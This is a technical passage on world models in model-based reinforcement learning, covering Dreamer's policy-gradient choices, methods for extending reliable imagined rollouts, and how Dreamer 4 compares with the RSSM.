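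All these environments have deterministic dynamics, few state variables and a known reward function. A model that returns one state for each sequence of actions cannot generate both outcomes of a coin flip. An RSSM can, because it samples a state at each step and feeds it into the next. That feedback is also the long gradient path that Ma and colleagues removed, so their design would need another way to represent chance before it could replace an RSSM.

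### The choice in each Dreamer version

The first Dreamer agent trained its policy entirely with pathwise gradients. Earlier agents such as SAC also differentiate a value estimate with respect to an action, but only for the action taken at that step. Dreamer differentiates through the transitions as well, so its critic only has to evaluate states.

In DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues mixed the two estimators with a weight $\rho$:

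$$-\rho\,\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\mathrm{sg}\big(R^\lambda_t-v_t\big)-(1-\rho)\,R^\lambda_t$$

DreamerV2 sets $\rho$ to 1 on Atari, which gives pure Reinforce gradients, and to 0 on robot control, which gives pure backpropagation through the dynamics. Each setting worked substantially better than the other in its own domain.

| Agent | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Pathwise, with straight-through gradients | Pathwise |
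| DreamerV2 (2020) | Reinforce | Pathwise |
| DreamerV3, first version (2023) | Reinforce | Pathwise |
| DreamerV3, revised (2024) and in *Nature* (2025) | Reinforce | Reinforce |

The Atari ablation used a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2 that mixed Reinforce and straight-through gradients. With straight-through gradients alone, the agent scored higher than the mixed version on 5 of the 55 games and lower on 44. Its average capped score fell from 0.25 to 0.15, slightly more than it did without KL balancing. With Reinforce alone, the agent scored higher on 18 games and lower on 24, so Reinforce contributed more than straight-through gradients.

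Hafner and colleagues conjecture that the bias of straight-through gradients hurt performance on Atari. In the earlier coin example, the estimator recovered only a fifth of the true slope in a single step, and a rollout chains many such steps. But DreamerV2 also uses categorical latents for robot control, where backpropagation worked better, so the harm on Atari must come partly from something else, such as the discrete actions or the abrupt changes in the games.

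DreamerV3's policy gradient estimator changed between versions of the paper. In the first preprint, Hafner and colleagues wrote that they followed DreamerV2, with backpropagation for continuous actions. The 2024 revision and the *Nature* version use Reinforce for both discrete and continuous actions. Neither lists the switch among DreamerV3's changes, and the ablations don't test it, so we can't tell whether it improved control or only allowed one rule for every task.

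Many descriptions of DreamerV3 still match the first version of Dreamer instead. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as backpropagating policy gradients through imagined steps. The documentation for PyTorch's *DreamerV3ActorLoss* specifies the pathwise gradient for agents with continuous policies, so such an agent built with it trains its actor differently from the published DreamerV3.

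### Pathwise gradients after DreamerV3

Other researchers have kept the pathwise estimator for continuous actions. *SuperMimic* (2026) trains a humanoid robot's controller by backpropagating through 32 imagined steps of a learned model, and uses a critic to estimate the reward beyond them. Over 32 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step would shrink the gradient to 3 per cent of its size, and a factor of 1.2 would multiply it by 342, so the method needs dynamics that keep the gradient at roughly the same size from step to step. SuperMimic attributes the stability of its long rollouts to training the model on multi-step predictions.

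*Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) handles actions that combine a discrete choice with continuous settings, such as which move to make and how hard. It trains the settings with pathwise gradients, and the full method trains the choice with an expected policy gradient instead of Reinforce. The full method also blocks the gradient through the critic's values to avoid relying on their slopes. As a result, the return provides no gradient for the settings if an imagined rollout contains no reward and no chance of ending.

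An agent can also use gradients through the model to choose actions during play. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans this way and averages 478 points on four control tasks, compared with 411 for Dreamer's actor alone. An earlier gradient-based planner averages 208, or 362 when it uses the learned policy. Even 362 is below the actor's 411, so following the model's gradient can make a good action worse. The averages come from three training runs per task, and on the two-link arm Dream-MPC and Dreamer differ by far less than the variation between results.

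### What vanishing gradients still limit

In the published DreamerV3, the actor minimises

$$-\sum_t\Big(\mathrm{sg}\Big(\frac{R^\lambda_t-v_t}{\max(1,S)}\Big)\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\eta\,\mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)]\Big)$$

where $S$ is the range of returns, $\mathrm{H}$ measures the randomness of the actor's choices and $\eta$ is 0.0003. The stop-gradient operator turns the return into a plain number, so no Jacobian of the dynamics multiplies the actor's gradient. A reward 14 steps after an action has a direct weight of about 47 per cent in that action's return, whether the dynamics contract or expand. Vanishing gradients across imagined steps therefore do not explain why DreamerV3's rollouts are short, and a more stable recurrence would not strengthen its actor's learning signal directly.

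The world model still trains by backpropagating through recorded sequences, where gradients fade and stop at the start of each 64-step chunk. Suppose the robot has to press a switch at step 10 to open a door at step 60. If the gradient is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, 0.5 per cent of it gets from the door opening back to the switch press. If the GRU doesn't learn to record the press, the critic gives the same value whether or not the switch was pressed, and Reinforce doesn't learn to favour pressing it. The actor's loss can't fix this, because its gradient never reaches the world model.

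Reinforce avoids the fading signal, but its estimates are noisy. If pressing the switch raised the average return by 0.1, and chance events in the rest of the rollout gave the return a standard deviation of 1, it would take about 800 rollouts of each choice for the difference to reach two standard errors. In the example where the return is the sum of the actions, lengthening the rollout from 15 steps to 50 would raise the variance of each estimate from 16 to 51. The returns would also include 35 more steps of prediction error.

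## Methods that extend reliable rollouts

A longer imagined rollout lets the actor learn from later consequences, but every extra step adds prediction error. Researchers have tried to train the model so that error grows more slowly, keep the agent away from unreliable predictions, cover more time with each prediction, and replace the recurrent network. Most of the measured gains come from models other than the RSSM, and most of these methods can't recover information the state has already lost.

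### Latent overshooting

The KL term trains the prior only from states that an image has just corrected. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues derived an objective called latent overshooting, which also trains it from states several imagined steps deep. Let $z$ stand for the whole latent state, and leave the actions out of the notation. A prediction from $d$ steps back averages over the imagined states in between:

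$$p(z_t\mid z_{t-d})=\mathbb E_{p(z_{t-1}\mid z_{t-d})}\big[\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,\big]$$

Substituting this for the one-step prior and applying Jensen's inequality as before gives a bound on $\ln p_d(o_{1:T})$, the log-probability of the images when the model must predict each state from $d$ steps back. The KL term now contains the average above, which has no closed form. A second use of Jensen's inequality moves the logarithm inside that average:

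$$\ln p_d(o_{1:T})\;\ge\;\sum_{t}\Big(\mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(o_t\mid z_t)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t\mid o_{\le t})\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,]\big]\Big)$$

The last expectation draws $z_{t-d}$ from the posterior and then rolls the prior forward $d-1$ steps to reach $z_{t-1}$. Setting $d=1$ gives the ordinary bound. Latent overshooting averages the bounds for all distances from 1 to $D$, with an adjustable weight on each distance's KL term. For distances above 1, it blocks the gradient into the posterior, so the predictions move towards the states inferred from images and not the other way round.

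In latent overshooting, the reconstruction term is the same at every prediction distance, so the decoder runs once per image. An earlier method, observation overshooting, decodes every multi-step prediction, which usually takes too much computation with images. Latent overshooting still adds computation. With PlaNet's 50-step chunks and distances up to its planning horizon of 12, the loss would have 534 KL terms instead of 50.

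Hafner and colleagues tested latent overshooting on the RSSM and on the DRNN, a model in which a sequence of stochastic states links two recurrent networks. It substantially improved the DRNN and several other models but slightly lowered the RSSM's scores, so the final PlaNet agent does not use it.

They do not explain the difference, but one possible cause is the second use of Jensen's inequality. Suppose the corridor's screen showed the result of a single coin flip from step 5 onwards. A model should learn that the result never changes. But when an overshooting term starts before step 5, the model imagines the flip independently, so its result disagrees with the recorded one half the time. The loss then trains a state that contains heads to predict tails, or the reverse. If such terms had the same total weight as the one-step terms, the loss would be lowest when the prior gave the coin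 a 75 per cent chance of staying the same at each step. After four imagined steps, the coin would match the recorded result 53 per cent of the time.

In PlaNet's tasks, velocities are similar to the coin because the first image doesn't show them, but later images soon do. This would be consistent with a small loss in performance, although nobody has tested the explanation on PlaNet.

### Training on the model's own predictions

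Scheduled sampling (Bengio et al., 2015) randomly feeds the network either the recorded previous item or the network's own prediction at each step of a training sequence. It uses predictions more often as training goes on. In an RSSM, the GRU would sometimes receive a prior sample instead of a posterior one.

Long runs of predicted inputs are rare until late in training. If half the inputs are predictions, 15 consecutive inputs are all predictions about once in 33,000 times, and at 90 per cent this happens about a fifth of the time. The targets still come from the recording, so a random event with lasting effects causes the same conflict as in latent overshooting. The conflict disappears if the environment is deterministic and the model knows its current state, which is nearly true of many robot tasks.

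Li and colleagues tested multi-step training on such tasks with RC-aux, their addition to the decoder-free LeWorldModel. RC-aux replaces the one-step loss with a loss on every step of an open-loop rollout. A second loss trains a small network to estimate whether the robot can get from one latent state to another within a given number of steps. The labels come from the recordings, so if one state appears eight steps after another, the pair is a positive example for a limit of ten steps and a negative one for a limit of five. The labels can be too pessimistic, because a shorter route may exist that no recording contains.

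With the planner unchanged, an ablation shows how much each loss contributes on Wall, the task with the largest gain, and on a task called TwoRoom:

| Training | TwoRoom | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Original objective, trained for longer | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Multi-step prediction only | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Reachability only | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| Both | 93.2% | 74.8% |

Multi-step prediction accounts for most of the gain on Wall but very little of it on TwoRoom, where teaching the model which states are reachable matters more. The planner can also use the reachability network to score its candidates, which raises the success rate on TwoRoom to 98.0 per cent. On a third task, Push-T, the original model already succeeded in 91.2 per cent of attempts, and RC-aux made no real difference. The extra network adds less than 4 per cent to the model's parameters and less than a millisecond to a planner call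 of about 35 milliseconds.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, combine multi-step training with a denser loss, which they call Hierarchical Forcing. Their model reads a window of recent latent states and predicts the state that follows each one. The window then moves forward by one prediction, with the model's newest output in the last position. As this repeats, predicted states gradually replace recorded ones in the window. After every move, the loss compares all the model's predictions, not only the newest, with the recorded states.

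They tested three versions of the model on LIBERO Long, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, in rollouts of 100 simulator steps. The image scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, so a score 10 higher means one-tenth the squared error.

| Training | Image score at the last step | Average image score | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 15.53 | 18.51 | 61.4% |
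| Own predictions fed back, loss on the newest output | 23.84 | 25.65 | 68.0% |
| Hierarchical Forcing | 25.22 | 27.90 | 71.2% |

Feeding predictions back cut the squared error at the last step to about a seventh, and the denser loss reduced it by roughly another quarter. The image scores come from only ten recordings. Each success rate comes from 500 episodes, so the difference between two rows has an uncertainty of about 3 points. The total gain of 9.8 points is well above that uncertainty, but the last 3.2 points could be noise.

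Neither group applied its training loss to an RSSM, but Tang and colleagues compared their agent with one whose latent model they trained in the style of Dreamer. On LIBERO Long, the Dreamer-style agent succeeded in 69.6 per cent of attempts and their own in 71.2 per cent. On another set of tasks, the rates were 77.6 and 84.8 per cent. The two models also regularise their latent states differently, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of multi-step training. PlaNet's small drop in performance remains the most direct evidence of how multi-step training affects an RSSM.

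Multi-step losses can also make optimisation harder. Tang and colleagues backpropagate through the predictions that the model feeds back to itself, so the world model's gradient contains the same kind of Jacobian product that DreamerV3 removed from its actor's gradient. If the dynamics expand, the world model's gradient can explode over a long training rollout.

### Short rollouts from real states

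An agent can also accept the model's errors and use only the first few steps of each rollout. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues built on their return bounds, takes this approach. Earlier methods often started rollouts at the beginning of an episode, so a long task needed a long rollout, and several of them were tested only on shortened versions of standard tasks. MBPO instead uses many short rollouts. It picks recorded states at random, runs the current policy for $k$ imagined steps from each, and trains the actor and critic on the results. Dyna is the special case in which $k$ is 1. Dreamer also trains on short rollouts, but starts them from latent states.

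The bound shows when this pays. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the distance between the current policy and the one that made the recordings, and $\varepsilon_{m'}$ the model's error on the situations that the current policy meets. Combining two of the terms in Janner and colleagues' bound, the gap between imagined and real return is at most

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

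The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, because the imagined behaviour depends less on the old policy. The second grows with every step that the model has to predict. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $k$ is above zero only if the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy (to within half a per cent at a discount factor of 0.99). At that discount factor, with $\varepsilon_\pi=0.05$, the best length is 11 steps for a model error of 0.045, 23 steps for 0.04, and 161 steps for 0.01. The formula can justify using a model, but it is too sensitive to the model's error to be used to set the rollout length in practice.

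Short rollouts can make a policy short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the rewards of branched rollouts stay close to the real ones. It also gives an example in which the rollouts have zero length, and the policy ignores future rewards and picks the same short-sighted action in every state. MBPO and Dreamer both use a critic to avoid this, which replaces some of the model's error with the critic's.

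The choice of starting states matters too. Tang and colleagues' policy receives a reward only when a task succeeds, and a short rollout from an early stage ends before then. They therefore start most rollouts near the end of the task at first and move the starting points earlier during training. This worked better than choosing starting points uniformly or always favouring late ones. In the corridor example, most rollouts would start at the doors at first.

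Some starting states support much longer rollouts than others, as with the simulated swimmer described earlier, but a fixed rollout length doesn't account for this. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

### Penalties on ensemble disagreement

Researchers usually estimate where a model is reliable by training several and comparing them. In MBPO, each network in an ensemble is trained on a different random resample of the recordings and predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state. At every imagined step, MBPO picks one network at random to make the prediction. A policy therefore gains little by exploiting one network's mistake, because another network may predict the next step.

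Agents that learn only from fixed recordings often go further and subtract a penalty from the imagined reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Two algorithms from 2020 made this approach popular. MOPO sets $u$ to the largest spread predicted by any network in its ensemble. MOReL instead ends the imagined episode with a large penalty once the networks disagree by more than a threshold. If the penalty is too weak, the agent still exploits the model's errors, and if it is too strong, the agent never departs from the recorded behaviour.

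Disagreement measures only the errors that the networks don't share. Suppose each network's prediction is off by a common error of 1 plus an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictions differ by only about 0.1, but each is off by about 1. Common errors are likely because all the resamples come from the same recordings. If the robot always found the corridor's left door unlocked, every network learns that it opens, and disagreement stays low even when the door is locked. The networks also usually have the same architecture and loss, so they tend to generalise in similar ways. In Kwon and colleagues' driving study, the disagreement among five transition networks did not reflect the obstacles that the model was losing.

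An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of networks. In a latent model, the disagreement covers the whole state, so uncertainty about a flickering background can hide whether the networks agree about the one object that matters.

### Predicting several steps at once

If every prediction adds error, making fewer predictions should help. PlaNet repeats each action several times. Tang and colleagues' model moves five simulator steps per prediction, so in a 100-step rollout it takes its own output as input 19 times instead of 99. When old errors neither grow nor shrink, a longer step reduces the total error if its own error is smaller than the sum of the errors it replaces. The agent has less control, however, because it commits to several actions before it receives another state.

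A fixed interval poorly suits environments where little happens for long stretches and then something changes, such as a door opening. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues suggested learning the intervals with a hierarchical model. Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues did this in THICK, a world model with two levels. The lower level predicts every step, but part of its state, the context, changes only occasionally. According to the project's page, *THICK World Models*, the higher level predicts only situations in which the context changes.

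In the corridor, the context might hold the lamp's colour and the fact that the robot is still walking. It would change at the lamp and again at the doors, so the higher level could get from the lamp to the doors in a single prediction. A fixed context also passes on its value and gradient unchanged, like a GRU whose update gate is fully closed. THICK is therefore one of the few methods here that could help with memory as well as compounding error. But the lower level still has to learn when to update the context, and in the corridor the only signal for that comes from the door.

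Hierarchy can also make prediction harder at the higher level. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides recordings into chunks of fixed length and trains a coarser model at each level. The agent performed poorly when the researchers summarised each chunk's actions as one of a few clusters. They suggest that strong compression makes the higher level look random, because the same abstract action can stand for many different sequences. For example, ten choices between left and right can form 1,024 sequences, so it takes 10 bits to identify one. If the sequences are grouped into eight clusters, the abstract action retains at most 3 of those bits, and the higher-level model has to treat the rest as random.

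Other designs apply the idea to policies and planners. *Hieros* (Mattes, Schlosser and Herbrich, 2024) trains a hierarchical policy that imagines rollouts at several time scales, with a world model built from state-space layers. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* searches at several time scales, which also reduces the number of action sequences the planner has to consider.

### How Dreamer 4 differs from an RSSM

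Better training and shorter rollouts leave the RSSM's capacity unchanged. In the Dreamer 4 paper, Hafner and colleagues describe the RSSM as lightweight and very fast to run, but difficult to scale to diverse data. Before Dreamer 4, transformer and diffusion world models had learned Atari games from little data, and the diffusion model DIAMOND had learned to simulate a level of the shooter CS:GO over short periods. Dreamer 4 combines transformers and diffusion at a much larger scale, with 2 billion parameters compared with the 200 million DreamerV3 uses for most tasks.

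Dreamer 4 trains its encoder before its dynamics model, whereas an RSSM trains the two together. First, a network called a tokenizer learns to compress video frames and reconstruct them, even with up to 90 per cent of an image's patches hidden. Its weights then stay fixed while a transformer learns to predict the compressed frames. Dreamer 4 has no prior or posterior, so it has no KL term between them and does not use DreamerV3's KL balancing or free nats. The tokenizer's training does not encourage it to leave out unpredictable detail, so the larger dynamics model must handle that detail.

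Dreamer 4 has no recurrent state either. It represents each frame as 256 tokens of 32 numbers each. The transformer reads the last 192 frames directly, which is 9.6 seconds at 20 frames a second.

The RSSM represents chance by sampling categorical variables. Dreamer 4 starts each new frame as random noise and cleans it up in four passes. In training, the program mixes every compressed frame $z_t$ with noise $\epsilon_t$:

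$$\tilde z_t=(1-\tau_t)\,\epsilon_t+\tau_t\,z_t$$

The signal level $\tau_t$ is 0 for pure noise and 1 for a clean frame. The network learns to predict $z_t$ from the noisy sequence and the actions. To generate a frame, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network four times. It moves the frame a quarter of the way towards the network's prediction after the first pass, a third of the remaining way after the second, half after the third, and all of it after the fourth.

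For the corridor's coin, the first prediction would be a blend of heads and tails, since noise contains no information about the flip. Over later passes, the frame drifts towards one face and the network's prediction settles on it. The network processes all the tokens together, so two tokens that both record the coin can agree. DreamerV3's prior can't ensure this agreement because it draws its 32 variables independently.

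This training also addresses compounding error. Diffusion forcing gives each frame in a training sequence its own random signal level, so the network learns to predict from an imperfect past. During generation, the program adds a little noise to the past frames to keep small imperfections from spreading. The method resembles Hierarchical Forcing but avoids running the model on its own output during training. However, random noise differs from the model's own mistakes. If the model puts the robot one position too far back in a sharp frame, tolerance to noise won't correct the robot's position.

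### What the Dreamer 4 paper measured

Hafner and colleagues added the parts of their model one at a time. They trained each version for 48 hours and generated 1,024 videos of 384 frames, about 19 seconds each, in response to actions from a fixed policy. They scored the videos by Fréchet video distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated clips differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The table lists some of the versions.

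| Version | Frames per second | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transformer, 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| The same with 4 passes | 9.1 | 875 |
| Plus training for large steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| Plus predicting clean frames, with the loss on them | 9.1 | 151 |
| Plus more weight on less noisy frames | 9.1 | 102 |
| Complete model | 21.4 | 57 |

Training for large steps teaches the network to match two short steps with one long step, and it nearly restored the quality lost by using only four passes. Most diffusion models predict the direction from noise to clean data instead of the clean data itself. Hafner and colleagues suspect that this causes fine-grained errors that build up over a long video. With the usual target and loss, their complete architecture had a distance of 124, more than twice that of the final model.

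The distance measures whether 16-frame clips look real, not whether the model responds correctly to actions. To test the responses, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside each world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. Dreamer 4 supported 14 of them. The larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, supported 5, and it often filled in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Oasis's smaller version and another model, Lucid, supported none. Dreamer 4 still had a short memory, and items in its inventory sometimes became unclear or changed.

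The paper shows that Dreamer 4 is much more accurate than earlier large Minecraft simulators. It compares Dreamer 4 with DreamerV3 only through example images, without measuring error, so it doesn't show how much more accurate Dreamer 4 is than an RSSM at a given number of steps.

Indirect evidence suggests that its rollouts are good enough to learn from. The agent that imitated the human players crafted an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of episodes before imagination training and 29.0 per cent afterwards. The average time it took fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The agent that only imitated never found a diamond. Imagination training made no difference to the easiest items, which both versions obtained almost every time.

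Dreamer 4 also adds a KL penalty to the actor's training objective for moving away from the imitated policy, which keeps the imagined behaviour close to the recordings. The penalty limits the same policy shift that appears as $\varepsilon_\pi$ in MBPO's bound, and it needs no ensemble. When the actor learns from a return, the objective uses only the sign of the difference between that return and the critic's estimate.

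Videos without recorded actions are hard to use with an RSSM because it takes the action as an input at every step. Dreamer 4 puts a learned placeholder where the actions would be. With actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video, its image accuracy improved 85 per cent as much as it did with all the actions. Hafner and colleagues also withheld the actions for all videos from two of Minecraft's three dimensions, which look very different from the main one. Image accuracy there still improved 76 per cent as much as it did with all the actions.

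### The cost of Dreamer 4

Training used 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU-v5p chips. The model generates 21 frames a second on one H100 GPU, just fast enough to play in real time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated), a survey of the field, lists slow sampling as the model's main drawback compared with earlier Dreamers.

The difference matters because agents train on many imagined steps. On Atari, DreamerV3 makes an update for every 128 steps of play, and each update imagines 15 steps from 1,024 states. A million steps of play therefore requires 120 million imagined steps. Generating them in one stream at 21 frames per second would take 66 days. Running many streams in parallel would shorten this, but DreamerV2 already ran 2,500 rollouts at once on one graphics processor in 2020. Dreamer 4 reduces the number of imagined steps by starting only one rollout from each recorded sequence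 instead of one from every step.

### World models in late 2026

No single test ranks world models in late 2026, because the leading systems are built for different problems. Much of the work has moved to large models trained on video, and *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* lists Genie, Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 as examples. Dreamer 4 is the strongest evidence that an agent can improve its behaviour inside such a model in a complex game. General-purpose language-model agents have since progressed much further in Minecraft without a latent dynamics model.

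In robotics, researchers increasingly start from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Tang and colleagues leave the VLA unchanged and train a small policy to correct its actions inside a compact latent model. This raised the success rate on LIBERO Long from 52.0 to 71.2 per cent, while a competing method that generates images and retrains the whole VLA reached 64.4 per cent. Tang and colleagues' method needed 13.5 hours on consumer graphics cards, and the competing method needed 30 hours on four H100s. The methods differ in both their world models and what they retrain, but the result shows that a gain of this size doesn't require predicting images.

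The RSSM is still a sensible choice when the environment is narrow, the agent collects its own data and computing power is limited. In Minecraft, for example, DreamerV3 learned from about 1,400 hours of its own play, with no human recordings. Much of the 2026 work described above, including R2-Dreamer, NE-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP, keeps the RSSM and changes how it is trained.

An RSSM's recurrent state has no fixed limit on how far back it can carry information, though the model often fails to learn to use this capacity. Dreamer 4 cannot use anything that happened more than 9.6 seconds ago unless it is still visible or an earlier frame has carried the information forward. In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 works around its short memory with a fixed list of subtasks, so the agent does not have to remember which tools it has already made.
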